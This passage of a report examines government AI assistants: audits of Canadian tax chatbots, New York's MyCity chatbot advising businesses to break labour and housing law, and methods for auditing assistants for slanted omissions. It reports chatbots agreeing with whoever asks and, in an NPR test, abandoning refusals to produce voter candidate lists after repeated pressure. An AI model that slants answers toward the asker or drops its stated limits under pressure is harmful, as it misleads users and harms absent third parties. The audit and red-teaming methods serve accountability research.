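| Charlie | 2 of 6 |
| Other public AI tools | 5 of 6 |

Newspaper headlines described the chatbot in the fourth row as "wrong most of the time", but six questions are too few to support that claim. If the questions had been a random sample of everything people ask, the 95% confidence interval for Charlie's true accuracy would run from about 4% to 78%. The interval for the public tools would run from about 36% to almost 100%, so the two overlap considerably. Counting the public tools as one, the two sets together contain seven correct answers out of twelve. If Charlie and the public tools were equally accurate, chance alone would split those seven at least this unfavourably for Charlie about one time in eight.

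The questions were not a random sample either. Hogan told the committee that the agency had given Charlie only general information about personal income tax, so it struggled when her staff asked about business taxes. Charlie might have done much better if they had asked only about personal tax, and worse if they had asked only about business. The test did show that the agency had released a chatbot that lacked the information to answer some reasonable tax questions, and that free alternatives did better on the same questions.

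Hogan's staff also criticised Charlie's replies, which "tended to be brief, offering limited context and minimal additional information", according to a passage of the audit that Nardi quotes. The count of two in six does not show whether the four failures would have led people to pay too much tax or too little, so we cannot tell from it whom Charlie's errors favoured.

### The same staff at 17% and 92%

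The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the audit but objected to the impression it gave. In *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), its opening statement and briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, the agency described 167 calls as a small sample. It added that about 80% of its calls concern a caller's own tax file, and that its evaluators had found staff to be 94% accurate on those calls. The auditors agreed that staff did much better on them. A few months later, in *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026), the agency put the overall accuracy of its staff at 92%.

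The same workforce can thus score 17% or 92%, depending on which questions are counted and who marks the answers. The auditors found that one likely reason for the weak answers to general questions was that accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's performance score. On some subjects, fewer answers were complete than accurate. Staff answered 56% of benefits questions accurately but only 33% completely, so at least 23% of the answers were accurate but incomplete. A fair judgement of a chatbot has to compare it with human advisers, who also leave things out, and not with an ideal official.

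That comparison may favor the chatbot that followed Charlie. The agency was already testing this generative assistant before the audit appeared, and the beta version answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025. In November the agency expanded the assistant's source material from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 so that it could cover businesses and trusts as well as individuals. The agency told parliament that tests before that release suggested an accuracy of about 90%. The assistant cannot see anyone's tax file, so it answers only general questions, which are the ones staff handled worst. If the 90% figure is right, it answers them far more accurately than staff did in the auditors' calls.

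But the 90% comes from the agency's own tests, and the agency has not published enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. When asked how many questions the assistant had answered correctly in use, the agency replied that it could not say precisely without reviewing every transcript. That is true, but a random sample would give a good estimate. If experts marked 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found 90% of the answers correct, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

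Such a check is worthwhile because the assistant receives so many questions. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports more than 657,000 between 23 February and 30 April 2026, when people were filling in their tax returns, but gives no accuracy figure. If 90% of the answers had been accurate, about 66,000 would have been inaccurate.

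The Canada Revenue Agency also describes the assistant differently depending on the audience. Before the filing season, it promoted its digital tools, including this one, as a way to find "reliable answers in minutes". On its help page, *CRA's online chat services*, it warns that the information may not be fully accurate and tells people to "use this information at your own risk". Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises people complete, accurate, clear and timely information. Whether a warning can cancel that promise is partly a question of liability, but a person who has read only the advertisement has little reason to double-check the assistant's answers.

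### A missing option in the source pages

The best Canadian evidence of a missing option concerns the web pages that the assistant depends on. The Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, François Boileau, handles complaints about the agency's service. His office's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) describes a review of what the agency's website told people about the Voluntary Disclosures Program, which can give relief to taxpayers who come forward to correct mistakes. The agency made the programme easier to use in October 2025. The office then found that many of the agency's pages, including the one on objections, appeals, disputes and relief, did not tell people enough about it.

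The office asked the agency to make all relief options easy to find and present them consistently, "so that taxpayers can choose the most beneficial option for their situation". The agency updated its pages. The review covered the website and printed material, not the assistant's replies, but an assistant that draws on Canada.ca would probably have repeated the gap when anyone asked how to correct an old return.

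Boileau supports some kinds of steering. In the same report, Boileau criticises the agency for sometimes listing every way to do something, such as changing an address, and leaving people to choose, when doing it online usually gives the best service. Boileau wants the pages to direct people more clearly to the online option. A wrong push does less harm here because it affects how people deal with the agency, not a legal right, but it may still be the wrong advice for somebody who struggles with computers.

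### Accurate, but not yet "golden"

Canada's government has also tested a second generative assistant, AI Answers. It covers the whole federal website, from work permits to pensions, and gives short replies with a link for the next step. It downloads official pages when someone asks a question, so it does not rely on old copies. Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which built it, ran three trials between June 2025 and January 2026, in which people asked 7,851 questions. Experts from the departments concerned helped to mark the answers. The team was testing its own product, but it published more about its scoring than the tax agency did.

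| Trial | Questions asked | Accuracy of scored answers | Positive user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% | 88% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% | 65% |

The second trial is the most informative because the team also reported how many answers were "golden", its word for fully correct and useful. Of the 994 answers that evaluators scored, about 95% were accurate but only 80.5% were golden, up from 66% in the first trial. Roughly one answer in seven in the second trial therefore contained no error but still fell short, and an agency that published only its accuracy rate would hide this.

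Not all of the weaker answers omitted information. In the third trial, the most common criticism was that a link led to a general topic page when the person needed a specific one. That takes the user extra time but does not conceal an option. The team did not report how many of the weaker answers left out a right or a condition, the number that would matter most for neutrality.

User feedback got worse as accuracy improved, possibly because the third trial included harder subjects, such as employment insurance and public service pensions. An agency that judged its assistant by thumbs-up ratings would have concluded that the first version was the best.

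Scoring also exposed faults in the official guidance. One department found outdated instructions for submitting forms and a gap in its information about the employment records workers need. Another found that content was missing and that instructions were not in plain language. When the source page was unclear, the assistant gave confusing answers.

The trials also offer some evidence on equal treatment. In the first, people used 19 languages besides English and French, and the assistant was less accurate in them. The team then improved translation and search. In the second trial, it scored 94 answers in 22 unofficial languages, and the distribution of scores was much like that for English and French. With about four answers per language, the team could easily have missed a serious weakness in any one of them. The scores also don't measure whether the assistant told people about the same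 options when they asked in different languages.

### New York: yes to the employer, yes to the landlord

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 under Mayor Eric Adams. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was meant to give business owners trustworthy answers drawn from more than 2,000 city web pages for businesses. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup, an investigative technology news outlet, and the local newsroom THE CITY tested it with questions a small business owner might ask. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that several of the replies would have led the owner to break the law.

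| Subject | What the chatbot told people | What the law says | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | An employer may take workers' tips | An employer may not | Employers |
| Housing vouchers | A landlord may refuse tenants who pay with them | A landlord may not, except in rare cases | Landlords |
| Cash | A business may refuse it | City law has forbidden this since 2020 | Businesses |

Housing vouchers are public money that helps people on low incomes pay rent. A landlord who followed the chatbot's advice would have illegally turned away tenants who use them. The chatbot also failed to give the city's correct minimum wage.

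In all three rows, the error favours the business asking the question over someone with less power who is not part of the conversation. This makes the errors especially hard to correct. A link to the official source protects the person asking, but the employer has little reason to click it when the answer suits him, and the waiter who loses his tips never sees the chat. The business may also face a claim or a fine for following advice from the city's own website.

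The model may simply have agreed with whoever was asking, but that would not explain one of its replies. "Can I take a cut of the tips?" invites a yes, and a tool for business owners mostly gets questions from their side. But after the first article, a lawyer who represents tenants asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord does not make repairs, and the chatbot answered with a firm no. Perhaps it leaned towards landlords because its source pages addressed businesses. Or perhaps the answer was partly chance, because when the reporters asked the same question twice, word for word, both replies differed drastically from the one the lawyer received.

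These are published examples, not a measured rate. The reporters were looking for advice that would break the law, and they printed the most striking cases. If the chatbot had also told shopkeepers they needed a permit they did not need, that error would have favoured the city or nobody, and it would have been less newsworthy. To learn whether MyCity's mistakes tended to favour business, someone would have had to ask a balanced set of questions and count the errors in each direction.

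The city at first defended the tool. Adams promised to fix it and have the best chatbot system in the world, and a senior adviser compared it to the online map service MapQuest in its early days. The city added a more prominent warning that the answers might be "inaccurate or incomplete" and that people should not treat them as legal or professional advice. When the reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

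Over time the city improved some answers and seems to have limited which questions the chatbot would answer. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it offline, with a notice that the beta test had ended.

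### What the scores leave out

Nearly all of this evidence, whether from GOV.UK Chat, Charlie or the Canadian call centre staff, includes incomplete answers. For the neutrality duty, it matters what those answers leave out. Scattered omissions, such as a link in one reply and a form number in the next, are a quality problem, but an assistant that regularly explains how to pay and omits how to object is steering people, even when no single reply looks suspicious. Neither the British 90% nor the Canadian "golden" rate distinguishes these cases. The operators could do so without collecting new data, by going back to the answers they have already marked and sorting the omissions by subject.

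Tax debts would be a good place to start. Since the autumn of 2025, Canadians who owe their tax agency 1,000 dollars or more have been able to set up a payment plan online without speaking to a collections officer. This is convenient for people who accept the debt. It also resembles the "Set up my payment plan" button in the invented case. The agency's accuracy figure does not measure whether its assistant tells people who ask about a debt that they can object to it or apply for relief.

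None of the faulty answers that LITRG and The Markup published clearly helped the finances of the government that ran the tool. LITRG's question about the heating payment is the closest to the overpayment letter, because it concerns money that the state may want back. GOV.UK Chat's opening line in that reply leaned towards the citizen, but one reply cannot show how it treats such questions in general. There is therefore little evidence for or against steering in an agency's favour, and the published accuracy scores don't settle the question because they would look much the same either way.

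## How can an auditor detect steering?

An auditor checking for steering needs tests that detect omissions and slant as well as false statements. Most of these tests already exist, and researchers and journalists have used them on benefit calculators, models that answer legal questions and chatbots that answer questions about elections. The auditor has to examine the assistant's answers and not only the operator's instructions, because an AI system can come to nudge people without anyone having designed it to, as *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) points out.

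### Scoring against a reference answer

The simplest method is to write a good answer in advance and compare the assistant's reply with it. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection for this purpose, CitizenQuery-UK, which has 22,066 pairs of questions and answers based on 2,781 pages of GOV.UK. Experts normally write reference answers, but here a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote both the questions and the answers from the official text. It imitated real posts on forums such as Reddit and wrote for invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs.

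The researchers tested 11 models on part of the collection. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and four ChatGPT models answered 500. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then split each reply into single claims and checked whether the reference answer supported them. Precision is the share of the claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines them:

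score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference contains 10 facts and the reply makes 12 claims, nine of them supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is 0.82. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Refusals | Claims beyond the number in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
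| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. They also answered from memory, so their scores are a poor guide to how well an assistant with retrieval would do. The pattern is still informative. The medians are higher than the means because most replies were good and a minority were very poor. The models hardly ever refused, and their replies were far longer than the reference.

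Making replies shorter did not reliably help. Six models wrote less when shown three sample answers to imitate, and five of those six scored lower. An agency that wants its assistant to be brief should check which facts the shorter replies leave out.

### A perfect score without the review

The scoring formula can miss an omission even when the reference is complete. Suppose the reference answer about the overpayment letter contains seven facts about paying and three about the review. An assistant explains the seven facts about paying in ten correct claims and never mentions the review. The reply still gets a perfect score. Precision is 1 because all ten claims are supported, and recall is 1 because the formula counts supported claims rather than the reference facts they cover.

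Something like this probably happened in practice. Claude 4.5 Haiku made nearly 17 more claims per reply than the reference contained, and its average score of 0.873 was possible only if the grader accepted roughly three quarters of its claims or more. A reference answer averages about 500 characters and contains far too few facts for each accepted claim to match a different fact.

If the reference omits the review, the test favours the wrong reply. For example, if the official page has only four facts about repayment, a reply that repeats them scores 1. A reply that adds two correct claims about the review has a precision of 4 out of 6 and scores 0.8. An agency that chose its assistant by this score would pick the one that didn't mention the review.

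Majithia and colleagues compared replies only with GOV.UK text because, in their view, "there is only one source of authoritative truth" for such questions. This is reasonable for a fee or a deadline. But where the tax authority's reading of the law is disputed, or a page leaves out a form of relief, an auditor who relies only on official guidance will miss any bias the assistant shares with it.

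The project's way of counting refusals is also awkward for an audit of neutrality. Refusals, which received no score, included replies that set out opposing perspectives and replies that pointed out a mistaken assumption in the question without answering it. If the woman asked how to pay back the 900 euros and the assistant told her that she might not owe the money, the reply could count as a refusal. The Open Data Institute, the London organisation that led the project, concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice". That is sensible when the alternative is a false deadline, but she can also lose 900 euros if the assistant doesn't tell her about a review.

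The remedy is for someone outside the agency to write the reference answers from statutes, regulations and court judgments. Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a small step in this direction, a pilot test of 30 questions about SNAP, the American food aid programme, with answers drawn from federal regulations as well as agency guidance. The test scores accuracy, completeness and tone. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small and now outdated model, was right about 40% of the time without policy documents to consult. An auditor can use a reference like this to find rights that the agency's website leaves out, but it may not reveal slanted wording.

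### Asking as a citizen would

In a mystery-shopper test, the auditor poses as a member of the public and uses the same channel as everyone else, as the Canadian auditors did when they phoned the tax agency. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026), a study of overloaded benefit call centres, mentions an American example. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office phoned the Social Security Administration every hour and found waits of 100 minutes, with only half the calls reaching a person. The IRS once used test callers too, but their artificial questions did not reflect what real callers wanted to know.

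An invented case helps an auditor detect steering because the auditor knows all the facts, including the payslips that contradict the agency's figures, and therefore knows which options the answer should contain. Test calls can also cover people whom official checks overlook. Federal checks on SNAP sample case files at random and look for payment errors. As Daw and colleagues note, these checks do not measure how many eligible households never complete an application. Someone who gave up because of a slanted answer may have no case file to sample.

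An auditor should continue the conversation after a chatbot's first reply. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a test by the American broadcaster NPR before the November 2026 midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, so a test with one question per chatbot would have recorded five refusals. NPR then told them that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts all but Gemini had produced lists of candidates. A researcher who reviewed the transcripts calls these replies "leaky refusals".

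An auditor of a benefits assistant could apply the same pressure. The woman might mention the review, get a balanced explanation and then write, "I just want this over with." The auditor would check whether the assistant still mentions the 30-day deadline or goes straight to the payment plan.

### Changing one detail

In a matched-pair test, an auditor asks the same question twice with one detail changed, to see whether that detail affects the answer. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answer, because the test measures only whether the replies are consistent.

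Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used the method on questions about benefits and legal rights. They started with 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose gender, age and ethnicity they knew. They placed each conversation before the same new question, such as whether the user qualified for a particular American benefit, and included every fact that mattered for eligibility. They tested two models that anyone can download, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and recorded the probability each model assigned to "yes" and "no", which is more precise than collecting one reply per question.

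They measured sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model's answers to two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Bias is a difference in the same direction across the whole set of questions. A model that treated women worse on half the questions and better on the other half would have high sensitivity and no overall bias.

Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified for benefits, although gender did not affect eligibility. On legal questions, the researchers recorded whether the answer favoured the user's side of the dispute. For example, "yes" favours a user who asks, "Can I refuse to let my employer track my location through my phone?" Llama 3's legal answers favoured women more often than men. An auditor who had tested only those answers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about benefits.

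These results probably overstate how much answers vary in ordinary use. For the legal test, Kearney and colleagues selected the questions on which each model was least certain. Both models, which are now old, had to answer yes or no, and the subject often changed abruptly after the earlier conversation. Some users may also have stated their gender or age, so their writing style may not account for all of the differences.

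An auditor can also change the language of a question. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, compared answers to four questions in English and Spanish in three American states. Among the replies about voting, 14% in English and 32% in Spanish were a refusal, an error message or no answer. If a benefits assistant showed the same gap, a Spanish-speaking citizen would have a strong complaint about unequal treatment, whatever the quality of the remaining answers.

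Political tests use the same logic, because an even-handed chatbot should treat both sides alike. Kearney and colleagues included factual questions on divisive subjects such as climate change. Both models leaned towards answers that suit a liberal worldview when the user was Hispanic or female, and a conservative one when the user was older. NPR used three invented voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. Four of the chatbots gave lists to both the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. Those four treated the two camps alike, but by the standard of the chatbots' own first replies, they should not have given any of these voters a list.

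An auditor can't tell whether a chatbot favors one side if the test questions all come from one side. *Innovating for the Public Good* asked chatbots about the main attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races. Reference sites such as Wikipedia supplied 4% of the citations for those questions, compared with 18% for other questions, so the hostile wording apparently changed which sources the chatbots used. But the study had no matching questions about attacks on Republicans, so it can't show whether the chatbots treated the parties differently.

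An auditor testing a benefits agency's assistant may learn the most by changing who is asking for the money. The citizen's question can describe a letter from the agency that runs the assistant or from a different public body, with the same right to a review in both versions. An impartial assistant should mention the review equally often in each.

Suppose it does so in 80% of replies about the other body and 70% of replies about its own agency. With the usual standards, which are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, the number of questions the auditor needs in each group is:

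7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

The figure 7.85 comes from those two standards. If the mention rate fell only from 80% to 75%, the auditor would need about 1,090 questions per group. The questions must all be different, since asking one question 290 times measures only how the assistant handles that question.

A matched-pair test cannot detect a slant that affects everyone equally. If the assistant pushes all citizens towards instalments, whatever their gender, language or creditor, every pair will match.

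### Counting the options and what they are worth

An auditor first needs a full list of the lawful options to calculate option coverage, the share of those options that an answer mentions. This list is easy to get for elections because the ballot is public. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested six chatbots for The Washington Post with addresses in every American county and collected more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not taking place, and the chatbots failed to name the voter's congressional district 48% of the time.

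A simple count of the benefits an assistant mentions can mislead because benefits differ in value. Suppose a British pensioner qualifies for one payment worth 900 pounds a year and another worth 2,400. An assistant that mentions only one of them covers half of her options, but it covers 27% of their total value if it mentions the smaller payment and 73% if it mentions the larger. If an agency's assistant regularly has higher coverage by number than by value, it is leaving out the options that are worth most to citizens and usually cost the agency most.

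Some options are hard to price. A review of the 900-euro overpayment is worth up to 900 euros, but its average value depends on how often people like this woman win. If they win 30% of the time, the review is worth 270 euros on average, before subtracting the time and worry it involves. For rights such as access to one's file, any price would be arbitrary, and the auditor may do better to list a few options that every answer must include. Even with good prices, coverage doesn't measure the order or tone in which an answer presents the options.

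### What an audit of a benefits calculator found

In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) came close to measuring option coverage on a large scale. They audited "Do I Qualify?", a Pennsylvania website where people entered their household's details and learned which of five benefits they might get. The site was ordinary software, not a chatbot, and the state did not publish its code.

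Their method had four steps. They built 68,983 realistic test households from census data, and a program filled in the website's form for each one. They translated the eligibility rules from statutes and policy manuals into computer code. Finally, they compared the website's answers with those of their own code and looked for a pattern in the disagreements. For three of the benefits, the published figures show which way the errors went:

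| Benefit | Eligible households that the website turned away | Ineligible households that it encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | at least 3,198 | 0 |
| Food aid | at least 497 | 0 |
| School meals | 19 | 939 |

The website turned away every household that asked about child care. It made the opposite mistake with school meals, encouraging a family of five with an income of $828,500 to apply when the limit was $55,815. Nothing in the audit indicates that the state intended either error.

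Escher and Banovic then used a matched pair to find the cause of one omission. The website listed a family of four as ineligible for food aid. The parents earned 39,000 dollars a year, their 16-year-old son earned 5,000, and the income limit was 41,200. Under the rules, the earnings of a schoolchild living with a parent do not count, so the family was below the limit. When a researcher entered the same family again with the son's income set to zero, the website listed the family as eligible, which showed that it had been counting his wages.

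The method works best where the law sets fixed limits that a programmer can write down. Rules on whether an overpayment was the claimant's own fault would be much harder to encode. Even with fixed rules, official sources can be wrong. Pennsylvania's manual on cash assistance still described a programme that the state had ended in August 2019, so an auditor who relied on the manual alone would have marked correct refusals as errors.

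### Whom do the errors favour?

After listing the errors and omissions, an auditor sorts them by who gains. Suppose 60 of an assistant's answers are faulty, and 42 of the faults would hurt the citizen while 18 would help her. If each fault were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.003). The split alone would not establish that the assistant favours the agency.

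But an even split may be the wrong comparison, because an answer that omits a right or a benefit nearly always hurts the citizen. Suppose that half of the 60 faults are omissions, and that 90% of omissions hurt the citizen even when the assistant has no slant. That gives 27 harmful omissions. If the other 30 faults are false statements that split evenly, another 15 hurt the citizen. The expected total is then 42 harmful faults, the same number the auditor found.

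The auditor should count false statements separately and check whether they split evenly between those that favor the agency and those that favor the citizen. For omissions, the auditor should instead compare options that cost the agency money with options that don't. If the assistant omits reviews and hardship relief three times as often as payment plans, the fact that omissions usually harm the citizen cannot explain the difference. The auditor can also compare the assistant with an independent adviser who answers the same questions, since advisers sometimes omit things too.

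The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent, but the 3,198 refusals of child care in Pennsylvania may all have come from one broken rule. Across the three benefits in the table, 80% of errors went against households (3,714 against and 939 in their favour). That figure mostly reflects the child care fault and obscures the school meal errors, nearly all of which favoured households. An auditor should group errors by cause and subject before counting them.

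The wording of the questions can also create a false pattern. If every question has the form "Am I entitled to this?", a model that tends to say yes will appear to favour citizens. Kearney and colleagues avoided this by balancing their questions so that "yes" favoured the user no more often than "no" did.

### Reading real conversations

Conversation logs contain people's actual questions, in their own words and with their misunderstandings, and may include questions the auditor didn't think to test. The Government Digital Service has experts read GOV.UK Chat's logs, and automated monitoring flags possible problems in live conversations for staff to review.

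The most important questions may be rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. At that rate, an auditor who picked conversations at random would have to read about 10,000 to find one such request. It makes more sense to search the logs for a subject first, such as letters about debts, and then read a random sample of the matches.

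An auditor can also use logs to find where people depend most on the assistant. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get little publicity. If benefits follow the same pattern, an auditor should read extra conversations about obscure benefits, where people have few other sources to check.

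Logs are also incomplete. A log may record that the assistant explained instalments, but if the woman never mentioned her payslips, the reader cannot know that a review was worth requesting. It also doesn't show what she did afterwards, or include people who gave up before typing anything. Sometimes there is no log. The Pennsylvania website erased people's entries after showing the result, so nobody could check later what real families had seen. Where logs exist, the operator holds them, so outsiders usually have to rely on its account of them.

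### Measuring what people decide

Steering is an influence on a choice, and only an experiment can measure that influence directly. A randomised trial assigns each person a version of an answer at random, so a lasting difference between the groups must come from the version they got. In the breakeven experiment, which used this method, one explanation of a pension moved people's plans by 15 months.

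Benefit offices have run such trials on real applicants, but they tested procedures rather than advice. Daw and colleagues cite one in Los Angeles that let food aid applicants phone for their interview when it suited them. Approvals rose by 6% and long-term participation by 2%. In Boulder County, Colorado, people who got a text message about flexible interviews instead of a letter completed the interview sooner and were 10% more likely to complete it at all. No published trial appears to have tested an AI adviser on benefits, taxes or legal rights in this way.

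A simple trial of the overpayment letter could give every citizen a complete and accurate answer, with half reading about the review first and half reading about the payment plan first. The agency would then count how many people in each group asked for a review within 30 days. To reliably detect a difference between 20% in one group and 18% in the other, the trial would need about 6,000 people per group. A large agency might reach that number within months, but an outside auditor would need the agency's help. The trial should not include a version the agency already believes is slanted, because some people who received it would lose money.

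Even a well-run trial measures only how much the answer changes what people do. If more people request a review when the answer mentions it first, that order may have informed them, or it may have pushed some of them into hopeless cases. To find out, the agency would have to track how many of the additional reviews succeed.

### Graders, versions and interfaces

Large audits usually rely on a language model to grade the answers, because no team of experts can read tens of thousands. In CitizenQuery-UK, the grader was also one of the 11 models tested. It came third on mean score, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2, a surprising result for a small model from 2024. Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. The separate tool that identified refusals wrongly flagged 0.67% of valid answers. All but one of the models had measured refusal rates of 0.8% or less, so most of the differences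 among those models could be the tool's errors.

An automated grader may miss slant if it learned from text similar to the assistant's training data. For example, it may not flag an answer that treats repayment as the natural response to an overpayment letter. Before using a grader, an auditor can have benefits advisers write 50 even-handed answers and 50 slanted ones, all accurate, and check whether the grader can tell them apart. If it cannot, people have to do the grading.

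Answers also vary between attempts, as reporters found when they asked MyCity the same question twice. By asking each question several times, an auditor can measure how often the assistant mentions the review, which matters more than whether it did so once. Majithia and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely wording every time. This makes a test easier to repeat, but it can hide an omission that affects one citizen in five.

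An audit can go out of date before it is finished. Innovating for the Public Good found that, over the whole study, chatbots cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites. In October, however, they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media, because the platforms had sharply reduced their social media citations. The law changes too, and the reference answers in CitizenQuery-UK started to go out of date as soon as officials edited the pages they were based on. An auditor should record the date and version of everything and repeat the test after each major update. Escher and Banovic suggest repeating their audit each year, when the government publishes new poverty guidelines.

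Finally, the auditor has to test the product that citizens use. The voting study by Innovating for the Public Good led to a dispute on this point. By October it had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI tools. In a sample from that month, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate information, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three.

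Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit told NPR that it had compared Claude's answers through the developer interface with those on the website and found them comparable. The comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. The nonprofit could have avoided the dispute by publishing matched answers from both interfaces with its main results.

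The difference matters even more for government assistants, because a test of Claude alone would miss the search, instructions and filters that GOV.UK Chat adds, any of which can remove mention of the review from an answer or restore it. An auditor can still use a developer interface to ask thousands of questions cheaply, as long as they also ask a few hundred of them in the government's own app and check that the answers mention the same options.

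## What can a citizen do after relying on a wrong answer?

An audit can show how often an assistant misleads people, but it does not repay anyone who acted on a bad answer. Suppose the assistant tells the woman with the overpayment letter that she has 90 days to ask for a review. She sends her request on day 60. The agency rejects it because the real deadline was 30 days, and she pays 900 euros that, according to her payslips, she never owed. Many countries have rules that excuse a late appeal, and a false deadline from the agency would be a good reason to apply them. This section assumes her country has no such rule, to isolate the effect of the law on wrong advice. Her chances of getting the money back then depend on which other country's law on wrong advice hers has copied.

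### United States: the Treasury does not pay for an official's mistake

In a dispute between private parties, a rule called estoppel lets a court stop someone from going back on a statement that another person relied on to their detriment. American courts have almost never applied it against the federal government, and the US Supreme Court's decision in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) shows how strict they are.

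In June 1974 a woman named Hansen asked a Social Security field representative whether she qualified for a benefit for widowed mothers. He wrongly told her that she did not. The agency's manual instructed staff to recommend a written application in doubtful cases, but he did not mention one. Hansen learned the truth in May 1975, applied, and received benefits for the previous 12 months, the most the law allowed. She also sought benefits for the 12 months before the interview. The court refused because Congress had made an application a condition of the benefit and the manual had no legal force. A court that enforces the application requirement despite wrong advice is also unlikely to excuse a late request for a review.

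The majority added that Hansen could have corrected the mistake at any time. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that Hansen had no reason to think there was a mistake, because people who know nothing of Social Security law give great weight to what Social Security officials tell them.

The US Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) went further. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, drew a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned 80% or more of his old job's pay. When he had the chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. A specialist told him that he would lose the pension only if he exceeded the limit two years in a row, and gave him an official form with the same rule. Congress had cut the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986, which put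 him over the limit, and he lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

Seven of the nine US Supreme Court justices ruled against him. The majority relied on the constitutional clause that allows money to leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised it. If wrong advice could bind the government, officials who disliked a limit on benefits could cancel it by telling people that it did not apply. The Court also considered the opposite danger, that the government might tell its staff to talk people out of benefits Congress wanted them to have, and answered that Congress could pass a law to compensate those people. That is little help to someone who has lost 900 euros. She could not sue for damages either, because the federal law that allows such suits excludes claims for both careless and deliberate misrepresentation.

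Congress passed such a law for Social Security in 1989, after Hansen's defeat. The regulation that applies it, the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, lets the agency backdate a claim if its own misinformation kept someone from applying. In the regulation's example, a widow asks the agency about a benefit at 60 and is wrongly told that she must wait until 62. When she learns of the mistake at 62, the agency can treat her as if she had applied at 60.

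The exception is narrow. As worded, it helps only people who failed to apply, not the widows who lost money by claiming their own pensions too early or a woman who wants to contest a debt. The misinformation must also come from a Social Security employee. The regulation does not accept information from other government agencies as proof, and the General Services Administration runs America.gov. Someone who loses a pension payment after asking that site may therefore have asked the wrong agency, as Richmond did when he went to the Navy instead of the pensions office.

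A chatbot run by Social Security itself would be a harder case. The Social Security Administration's staff instructions, *Misinformation* (2023), exclude general information on its website. A chatbot's reply to one person's question is more like a letter than a web page, but the chatbot is not an employee.

### United Kingdom: a clear statement without qualifications

British courts can hold a public body to what it has told people. Someone who had good reason to rely on an official statement may have a legitimate expectation that the body will act on it. The statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", according to case law quoted in Tax Journal (2014), and a taxpayer who asks for a ruling must put all her cards "face upwards on the table".

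If the woman owed tax instead, she would be dealing with HMRC, which starts from the position that wrong advice does not bind it. *ADML1300*, a page of HMRC's internal manual, allows an exception only when the case passes six tests. The taxpayer must have made plain that she wanted fully considered advice and what she would use it for. She must have supplied all the relevant facts, received a clear answer without qualifications and acted on it. She must stand to lose if HMRC applies the correct rule, and applying it must be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. HMRC's public statement is somewhat less strict. According to Tax Insider's summary, HMRC accepts that its mistake binds it if people could reasonably expect to rely on the advice and a change of position would be very unfair.

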